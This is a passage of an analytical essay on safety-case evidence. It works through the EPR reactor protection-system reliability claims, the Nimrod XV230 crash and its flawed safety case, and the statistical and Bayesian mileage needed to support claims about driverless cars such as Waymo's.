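On 16 April 2009 the regulator sent EDF and AREVA a formal regulatory issue, RI-UKEPR-002. A regulatory issue is a concern serious enough to stop a design from being approved if the companies do not resolve it. This one had five parts, and only the first was about reliability figures. In that part, the regulator asked the companies to find ways to rely less on the two platforms, to consider a hardware backup, and to justify every figure alone and in combination.

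Other parts concerned how the systems fitted together. Nuclear engineers sort systems into safety classes, with Class 1 the most important. In the EPR, systems of a lower class could send signals into the Class 1 Protection System, for example to permit or block some of its actions, so a fault in a less carefully built system might interfere with a shutdown. British practice was to let information flow only outwards from a safety system. The inspector also found the arrangement too complex and too interconnected, and noted that the same company had originally developed both platforms. The main control room had no Class 1 displays or manual controls, and operators appeared to depend on a Class 3 system to shut the reactor down by hand. The remaining parts concerned the classification of several other systems and the response times of the networks.

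EDF and AREVA responded with changes to both the claims and the equipment:

| System | Technology | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection System | Computer (Teleperm XS) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Safety Automation System | Computer (SPPA-T2000) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | Hardware without software | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |

The new hardware system would protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed completely. The companies also added Class 1 displays and manual controls, and made network communication from the Protection System one-way, with any exceptions to be justified individually. The regulator closed the issue in November 2010, after the companies had dealt with most of the main actions, and carried the rest forward.

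The claim for SPPA-T2000 was weakened from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², although the original claim did not exceed the 10⁻⁴ limit, so the limit alone cannot explain the change. The contractor had objected that 10⁻⁴ was unrealistic for standard commercial equipment, and 10⁻² was much closer to what the regulator expected of a Class 2 computer system.

If all three systems can respond to a fault and they fail independently, the revised figures multiply to 10⁻⁹, as before. The Protection System and the hardware backup alone give 10⁻⁷, the same as Sizewell B. The companies had therefore kept the ambition behind their original number but spread it over three systems, each with a more modest claim, and one of the three could not suffer a software failure.

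### Justifying the new figures

The revised figures were lower, but they still needed evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) lists the justification of these figures, alone and in combination, among the matters that EDF and AREVA had to settle before safety-related construction could begin. The hardware system also needed its own safety case. In *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the regulator asked for a justification of each major part and warned that if the designers used programmable chips, they would have to meet some of the requirements that apply to software.

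Multiplication remained the most delicate step, because a shared component limits the reliability of everything that depends on it. If three systems each work perfectly but receive their measurements through the same device, and that device fails once in 100,000 demands, the combined pfd cannot be better than 10⁻⁵. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes such a component in the EPR, a signal-processing system that prepared sensor readings for all three protection systems and used some computer-based modules. The companies responded to this concern by proposing different types of signal-conditioning equipment.

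EDF and AREVA also compared the two computer platforms in detail, using a newer version of SPPA-T2000 because the original was becoming obsolete. They found that the supposedly different platforms shared hardware and software components, including some firmware and communication chips, so the regulator had been right to question the multiplication. The companies agreed to replace or avoid the shared components.

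By March 2013 the Office for Nuclear Regulation had accepted that the companies could claim the three figures in combination, provided they completed the independence analyses as the design progressed. The reliability data for the hardware system still came from existing modules that AREVA had yet to develop further.

A year later, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *NNB GenCo Ltd* (2014) assessed a safety report from the company licensed to build Hinkley Point C. That report gave the revised figures and described the hardware backup, which would combine magnetic logic, like Sizewell B's, with solid-state relays. The inspector rated this part of the report below standard because the design information was incomplete and several systems were still under development. The redesign made the claims more credible, but much of the evidence for them did not yet exist.

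### How many tests does 10⁻⁴ need?

For the Protection System, part of that evidence would come from statistical testing, in which engineers select simulated plant events at random to represent real demands. The inspector considered this "the only way that probabilistic claims can be validated for complex systems".

A system with a pfd of q has a chance of (1 − q)ⁿ of passing n independent tests, and 99% classical confidence requires this chance to be at most 1%. The number of tests needed is therefore

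n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 4.6 / q

For 95% classical confidence the chance has to be 5%, and the number of tests is about 3/q. The results, rounded up to whole tests, are:

| pfd to be demonstrated | Failure-free tests for 95% classical confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% classical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

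A claim of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs about 30,000 tests at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%, which the regulator's guide rounds up to 50,000. If each test took ten minutes on a single set of equipment, 46,050 tests would take about 320 days. The original claim of 10⁻⁵ would take nearly nine years to test, and 10⁻⁹ about 88,000 years. The formula does not apply if a test fails or the tests are not independent.

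EDF and AREVA were initially unfamiliar with the idea of independent confidence building. They committed to a minimum of 5,000 tests on representative hardware and proposed to investigate, as research, running 50,000 on a simulator. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would pass all 5,000 tests about 61% of the time, so success would give only 39% classical confidence in the claim. Success would have been enough for a claim of 10⁻³. The inspector continued to expect 50,000 tests on representative hardware.

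The companies eventually agreed. The Protection System has four divisions, parallel sets of equipment that vote on whether to shut the reactor down. Under the final plan, engineers would run 46,500 statistical tests on equipment configured as one division, just above the 46,050 needed, and 500 on each of the other three division configurations. They would run another 500 tests per division on functions that are not present in all four. The total is 50,000 tests, 48,000 of them statistical.

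The plan supports 10⁻⁴ best for functions in the heavily tested division. A function found only in another division would get at most about 1,000 tests, which could demonstrate a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻³ at 99% classical confidence. For that function, the companies would have to rely more on other evidence. They planned to analyse the source code without running it, and to compare the compiled program with the source code to check that compiling had introduced no errors. For the Safety Automation System, where the claim was a weaker 10⁻², they proposed 500 tests based on statistical principles, slightly more than the 459 in the table.

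The regulator required the Protection System tests before the reactor first raises power. The 2013 close-out report therefore contains a commitment to test but no results. This was partly unavoidable, because engineers have to test the final software, which did not yet exist. But a failure at that stage would be expensive, because the reactor would already be built and its owners would be waiting to start it.

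### Why the design changed

The challenge to the original figures led directly to the lower claims, but not to the one-way communication or the Class 1 displays and controls. The regulator would have raised the objections behind those design changes even if EDF and AREVA had claimed only 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² from the start.

The hardware backup is harder to attribute. The regulator's limit made the original claims untenable, and the sensitivity study showed that the plant needed them, which together made a strong case for additional protection. But the regulator already preferred a hardware backup for any plant that needed better than 10⁻⁴, because it doubted that two computer systems would fail independently. Even with claims of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the two computers would have needed a special case to justify their combined figure of 10⁻⁶.

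An EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already included a hardware backup, as did Sizewell B. The Health and Safety Executive took the Finnish example as a sign that the backup was practicable and necessary for a modern plant, and suggested it to EDF and AREVA as a possible solution. An experienced inspector could have recommended the same thing without the sensitivity study, but the study probably made it much harder for the companies to refuse, since they had shown with their own risk model that lower claims were not enough.

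One could object that this risk was partly a result of the cautious limit. The ATLAS Consortium, a group of risk analysts whom ONR commissioned to study software in risk models, held workshops on the problem in 2022. The group points out that most figures in a risk model are best estimates, so a deliberately pessimistic figure for software can dominate the results. By then, ONR's guidance called for 95–99% confidence when developers justify a safety system, but usually 50% for figures in a risk model. A run of 46,500 failure-free tests supports a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% classical confidence and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%. The original 10⁻⁵ may therefore have been less optimistic than it looked as an input to a risk model.

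This objection has some force against the limit for a single system, but it does not justify the combined figure. In 2009 the companies had no such test results, and choosing a lower confidence level does not make two computers independent. The workshops did not produce a better number either. ONR's inspectors said there was still no agreed way to assess software reliability accurately, and worried that best estimates could be used to slip weaker claims into the safety case.

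The EPR case supports Zhao and colleagues' 2020 argument about steering, since the companies changed the plant and planned a test programme ten times larger than the one they first offered. It gives less support to CBI's detailed calculations, because a round number in a guide and an ordinary risk model were enough to expose the problem. CBI might have helped the companies decide how much more evidence a claim of 10⁻⁵ would need, but they no longer needed that claim once they had chosen to add hardware.

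Risk calculations also showed where the companies could leave the design alone. For faults that require a pfd of 10⁻⁴ from the Protection System, the regulator expects two different measurements to be able to trigger a shutdown. EDF and AREVA provided two only for frequent faults. In another sensitivity study, they claimed a pfd of only 10⁻³ wherever there was a single measurement, and the plant still met its risk targets.

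A separate hardware calculation showed that a few protective functions would miss their reliability targets, including one that shuts the reactor down before boiling at the fuel surface interferes with cooling. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation asked why this was acceptable, EDF and AREVA agreed to modify the system or its periodic tests, for example by checking the equipment more often.

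## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that hid its gaps

In the EPR assessment, the developers changed the design after the regulator challenged their figures. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, also failed to support its claim, but the people responsible signed it off and the fleet kept flying. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

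The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a hot-air duct had ignited the fuel, which had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling. After the review, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the duct and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed. A study of component failure rates alone would therefore have missed the danger.

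### Building the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody from the Nimrods' base at RAF Kinloss took part, and few people there knew the safety case existed.

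The review's executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a large gap in BAE Systems' analysis, which left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had recommended only further work.

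Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the customer's project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Either could have found out by reading the reports, but the project team had delegated the work to a relatively junior person and did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

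The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to record what they thought they already knew.

BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel is uncertain because most of the wreckage disappeared. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and the team would have had to deal with the duct wherever the fuel came from.

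### How the three benefits were lost

Zhao and colleagues expected a disappointing assessment to make the link between evidence and claim clearer. In the Nimrod case, some of the evidence misdescribed the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several examples. The analysts counted on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but there was none. They wrote that the hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply an air-conditioning system. They relied on duct insulation that had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections.

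They also estimated that a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between pipes, would occur once in a million flying hours. The review reports 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, for example, the analysts' figure would mean one leak a century, and the 1988 rate would be 3,000 times as high. They may have meant the figure to apply to a single coupling, but each aircraft would then have needed 3,000 couplings to account for the 1988 leaks.

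A mechanic or flight engineer could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But the people best able to challenge the evidence had little chance to do so, because the full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The assessment did reveal some gaps. BAE Systems' own records showed which hazards were open, and counting them required no probability theory, but this information didn't get from the analysts to the people who had to decide whether to accept the work. Other gaps were never recorded. Crews knew that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling, and that fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage could get in again through joints and seals, but nobody connected this with the hot duct a short distance behind the valve.

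Because the safety case hid the gaps, nobody worked on them. The project team could have looked for evidence about H73, or the RAF could have restricted refuelling or the use of the duct until engineers found a permanent solution. Once the team had rated the hazard "Tolerable", neither seemed necessary. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the fire risk remained.

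### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among the main criticisms of safety cases. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can usually find some. The bias may also affect regulators. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators come to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary.

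Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases generally, calling them self-fulfilling prophecies. He was wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that branches down from a claim to the evidence, because an engineer can easily begin with the desired answer and arrange the logic to fit. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would argue that they had controlled the risks, not that the system was safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) advises inspectors to assume that something is unsafe until somebody proves otherwise. It also warns them about cases in which expert judgement nearly always supports the claim. Any organisation can usefully check its own assessments for this pattern, since some honest assessments should fail to support the desired claim.

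Not everyone accepts Leveson's diagnosis. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why the engineers who check designs for the American aviation regulator do not suffer badly from the same bias. In another discussion on the mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached them. These are practitioners' impressions from before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which exposed serious weaknesses in that form of certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

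Confirmation bias may well explain why people believed a leak rate that the Nimrod's maintenance records contradicted, or why the project team rated H73 "Tolerable", but it does not explain why BAE Systems withheld the number of open hazards. The company's staff had found and recorded information that counted against the claim. Their failure to tell the customer was a matter of honesty, and a better way of weighing evidence would not have corrected it.

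### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people who build a case in support of a system are at risk of confirmation bias. In Assurance 2.0, they therefore make it part of the work to search for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the Nimrod's maintenance records, which contradicted the claim that leaks were rare. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, though the claim may still be true. For instance, if a duct's insulation has gaps, the presence of insulation is not enough to show that the duct's surface is cool.

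The engineers record each defeater, then either show it is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Anyone writing one for the Nimrod would have had to explain how the aircraft could catch fire, and a hot duct close to leaking fuel would have been an obvious place to start.

They also want assessors to ask whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" does badly on this test. The manual lists three earlier Nimrod losses, one of them an aircraft whose crew ditched it because of a fire they could not put out, so the record was not as reassuring as people assumed. Even without those losses, it would have been weak evidence about this particular fire. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling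 equipment in about 1989, so by the end of 2004 the fleet had about 15 years' experience with it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior opinion gives the chance of two more years without such a fire as

15 / (15 + 2) ≈ 88%

if the amount of flying stays the same each year. The remaining 12% is far too high for an accident that kills everyone on board. The fleet had also become busier since the late 1990s, which makes the earlier years even less reassuring. This does not show that the aircraft was unsafe, but 30 years of flying gave the team no good reason to stop looking.

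Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, a method built around the search for defeaters. Engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false and become more confident in the claim as they use evidence to eliminate those doubts. They report the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. If each Nimrod hazard had counted as one doubt, the score could not have been better than six out of ten, however much favourable evidence there was. The score is not a probability, because the remaining four doubts might be trivial or fatal, and it leaves out doubts nobody has thought of. But with such a score, the number of open hazards would have appeared on the first page.

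Neither method protects against somebody who dismisses a defeater on poor grounds. H73 was already on the list, and the project team dismissed it as "Tolerable". Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent, diligent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that such reviewers usually arrive late and look at the case only occasionally. The Nimrod had an outside reviewer, QinetiQ, but a reviewer is useful only if it reads the work, knows enough to question it and is willing to withhold approval.

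Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard much the same from a former railway inspector during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Reporting a disappointing result

A conservative calculation could have made the open hazards harder to hide. Suppose an aircraft has 100 hazards, and engineers have shown that each of 60 has a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ of causing a crash in any flying hour. They have not finished work on the other 40, and cannot yet defend a figure better than 10⁻⁴ for each. Adding them together gives an upper bound on the total risk of

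60 × 10⁻⁷ + 40 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.004

or four crashes in a thousand flying hours. Practically all of this comes from the unfinished work. In a conservative calculation, missing evidence makes the result worse, whereas the Nimrod team could leave hazards unexamined without any visible effect on its conclusion. This is a real advantage of the method that Zhao and colleagues recommend.

The advantage disappears if people supply bad inputs. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. An analyst who used the one-in-a-million leak rate and assumed that the non-existent suppression system would put out nine fires in ten would have underestimated the fire risk by a factor of 30,000. Conservative Bayesian inference cannot correct a false statement about what is installed in the aircraft. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that people sometimes use an impressive-looking probabilistic analysis based on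 poor data to justify doing nothing.

Somebody also has to be willing to report the result. The EPR's developers faced a regulator that could refuse to approve the design and had hired its own contractor to question their evidence. The MOD both operated the Nimrod and was responsible for certifying it. Its logistics organisation had been told to cut costs by 20% in five years, and delays to the replacement aircraft kept the old fleet in service. A frank safety case might have led to restrictions on aircraft that commanders needed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, has described the "apologetic safety case" that can result, written to make excuses for a finished system because nobody wants to pay for a redesign.

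The government's response to the review included plans for a military aviation authority and for changes to how the MOD managed airworthiness and dealt with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Haddon-Cave had also recommended that the MOD bring safety cases in-house and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role in writing them.

In its manual, the new Military Aviation Authority tells teams to start a safety case early, while they can still gather missing evidence and change the design if the argument is hard to make. But the authority has found that safety cases are still too often just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument linking it to the claim.

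## Driverless cars: how many miles support which claim

The Nimrod team treated 30 years of flying as proof of safety without asking what claim those years could support. For driverless cars, researchers have carefully examined how many miles of driving are needed to support a given claim. The number ranges from a few hundred to more than any fleet could ever cover, depending on the claim and on what the assessor already believes.

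### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were at least that safe. Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with this widely cited study.

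The calculation is the same as for the EPR's protection software, with miles in place of demands and the same small, independent chance of a death on every mile. For 95% classical confidence that the cars match human drivers, the number of miles they must drive without a death is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive about 275 million miles. In 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive 20 million miles without a death about 80% of the time.

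The RAND figure is the same for every car because the calculation does not include anything the assessor knew before the test. A car with a carefully verified emergency system has to drive as far as one whose system was never verified.

### What prior confidence is worth

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) takes that knowledge into account. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor starts with an engineering goal, ε, the death rate the developers were trying to achieve, and assigns probability θ to the claim that the car has achieved it. The assessor also sets a lower bound on the death rate that no car can beat with current technology, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway however good the software is. In their examples, this bound is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile.

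Many priors fit these two statements. The theorem identifies one that gives the least confidence in a claimed bound, p. It puts all of θ at a single rate x₁, between the floor and ε, and all the doubt at a single rate x₃, which is p or worse. After k deaths in n miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θA / [θA + (1 − θ)B]

where A = x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and B = x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A and B measure how well each of the two rates predicts the record.

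If nobody has died, the worst case is that x₁ is ε and x₃ is p. A rate lower than ε would make the clean record more likely, and so make the assessor more confident. A rate much higher than p would probably have caused a death already, so the clean record is weakest at ruling out a car that only just fails to meet the claim.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by e raised to the power n(p − ε). Zhao and colleagues take a goal a hundred times better than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. With θ at 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the driving must multiply them by 2.11:

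n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

With θ at 0.1, the odds that the goal has been met start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts out thinking the goal is as likely as not to have been met needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure.

The conservative method requires only a quarter of the miles that RAND does because the assessor is already 90% confident before the car reaches a public road. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no miles.

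The figure of 69 million is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues would look for that evidence in a separate safety subsystem with a simple function, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers could perhaps build this subsystem without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. As with aircraft software, the record of similar systems could help the assessor set θ.

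Stopping safely is harder than it sounds, however. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that Waymo's mistakes nearly always involved too much caution. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Moving after a collision can be just as dangerous. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise hit a woman, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A developer who wanted to base 90% confidence on a simple stopping system would have to show that it could choose when and where to stop, which requires a much more complex system.

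### Claims that no mileage can support

A developer might want to claim more than parity with human drivers. The table gives the miles without a death for 95% confidence in stricter claims, with the same goal of a hundred times better:

| Claimed death rate | Classical method | CBI with θ = 0.9 | CBI with θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
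| 10 times better | 2.7 billion | 0.76 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 50 times better | 14 billion | 6.9 billion | 47 billion |
| 100 times better | 27 billion | Never | Never |
| 200 times better | 55 billion | Never | Never |

When the claim equals the goal, the two rates in the worst prior are practically the same, so any driving record is about equally likely under either. Confidence therefore stays at θ however many miles the car drives. When the claim is stricter than the goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the assessor has given no reason to put any of the 90% below ε, and all of it could lie on rates that meet the goal but not the claim.

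A developer who saw only the classical column would conclude that it takes 55 billion miles to support a claim of 200 times better. CBI shows that the developer first needs reason to believe the rate is below ε, perhaps from better verification of the safety subsystem or from data on comparable systems.

Taking "never" literally would be unreasonable, though. Anyone who had watched a fleet drive 55 billion miles without a death would believe, and be right to say, that it was far better than the goal. In practice this makes little difference, because a developer that has to decide soon will not have that many miles.

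### After one death

A single death changes the calculation a great deal. Zhao and colleagues consider a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, a little under 40% of the human rate. With one death and θ at 0.9, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles for 95% confidence, while Bayesian inference with a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion.

The increase comes from the floor. While the record was clean, the worst place for the favourable 90% of belief was ε. Once somebody has died, the worst place is the floor, because a death is almost impossible at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and therefore counts heavily against the belief that the car is that good. With θ at 0.9, the number of miles after k deaths is approximately

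n ≈ [k × ln(p / floor) + 0.75] / p

For the human death rate this gives:

| Floor (deaths per mile) | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 69 million | 1.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 69 million | 0.9 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 69 million | 0.5 billion | 0.9 billion |

Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the claim, and then one of its cars kills somebody. To restore the same confidence, it would need another 1.5 billion miles with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, or about 850 million if it could justify a floor of 10⁻¹². The company can ignore the floor while its record is clean, but after a death, using an argument about tyre failures to justify the higher floor could reduce the driving needed by more than 600 million miles.

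Few people would have guessed that the answer depended on how safe a car could possibly be, so this is a good example of an assessment that identifies missing evidence. It also shows how loose the bound has become. After 1.6 billion miles, a fleet with the human death rate should have killed about 17 people, and a fleet at the floor would have had less than one chance in 600,000 of killing anyone. Neither rate plausibly explains a single death. The worst prior gives no probability to the obvious explanation, a rate of roughly one death per billion miles.

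The effect becomes extreme with more deaths. The RAND study also estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that cars were 20% safer than human drivers when some deaths do occur. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths, and CBI then requires 79 billion miles. A fleet with that record would have killed one person for every 1.8 billion miles, so it would look sixteen times safer than the claim requires. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on grounds of public safety. But an assessor who accepted the larger figure would be refusing a well-supported claim because of a prior that nobody could still believe. The assessor should instead state a belief about the rates in between.

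### What Waymo's record supports

According to Waymo's online safety hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates imply three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

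Luck cannot explain a difference of that size. If we treat the human figure as exact, three crashes give 95% classical confidence that Waymo's rate is less than a seventh of it. The CBI theorem also supports the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers on this measure, even for a sceptic. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence that Waymo's rate was a tenth of the human one, and with a floor of 10⁻¹², would now have more than 99.99% confidence that it was lower than the human one. The same prior beliefs would not support a claim of fivefold improvement, because after three crashes the low floor again makes the bound very loose.

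Deaths are a different matter. Reports identify two fatal crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars before the end of June 2026:

- In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* cites a columnist and former Waymo adviser who wrote that Waymo was apparently not to blame.

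A third followed in August 2026, after the period the hub covers and outside its five areas. Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* that an SUV had struck the victim first.

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo's count of two is only slightly lower, and a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. But this comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo notes that the average police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles. If the same is true of fatal crashes, human-driven cars would have been involved in about five over that distance, and a fleet with the same rate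 would have two or fewer about 10% of the time.

An assessor could instead count only deaths that a Waymo car caused. The national rate is a fairer comparison here, since each death can usually be assigned to one driver, although pedestrians and cyclists cause some. The reports attribute no death to Waymo, and with a count of zero, 271.3 million miles give 94.8% classical confidence that the cars match human drivers, just short of the usual 95%. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, which puts the recent pace at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million in early July.

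The choice of what to count matters far more for CBI. If the count is zero, an assessor with θ at 0.9 now has at least 99.4% confidence that Waymo's cars match human drivers, and one with θ at 0.1 has 67%. If the count is two, both have almost no confidence, and the first assessor would need 3.0 billion miles, or about fourteen years at the recent pace.

This collapse mostly reflects a poor choice of floor. A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ may be reasonable for deaths caused by mechanical failure in the car, but it makes no sense for a count that includes people killed by other drivers. Even a perfect car can be hit while standing in a queue. If an assessor could show that other road users cause at least one death per billion miles around a perfect car, the floor would be 10⁻⁹. The goal of a hundred times better than human drivers would then be impossible, because it is below the floor. With a more modest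 goal of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and θ still at 0.9, the requirement after two deaths would fall from 3.0 billion miles to about 560 million, which Waymo could reach in a year and a half if no more deaths occurred.

The missing evidence is therefore about how often a blameless car ends up in a fatal crash. The two deaths cannot provide it, because the formula already uses them, but records of crashes between human drivers might. In related work, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The remaining 18% suggest that some deaths are beyond the car's control, although a better car might have avoided more of these crashes.

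Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison in the places where it operates, and that it will publish one when its calculations indicate that a difference might be detectable. This is a sensible response to a gap in the evidence that ordinary classical statistics was enough to find. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was more sceptical about robotaxi safety in general. The title fits the evidence on deaths much better than the evidence on serious injuries.

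### Different benchmarks and different roads

The RAND target and Waymo's comparison use different measures of human driving. RAND uses the national average death rate on all kinds of road. Waymo uses the rate at which human-driven cars are in crashes of a given severity, on the types of road it uses in its own areas, excluding freeways. Waymo also weights its figure towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. The human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A 95% reduction against Waymo's benchmark cannot be converted into a multiple of the national death rate.

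Human drivers and driverless-car companies also differ in how fully they report crashes. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which found 68% fewer crashes per mile. IIHS notes that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while companies have strong reasons to report theirs. Waymo corrects its figure for human drivers for unreported injuries in general, but not for serious ones. Any serious crashes missing from the human record would make the true difference larger.

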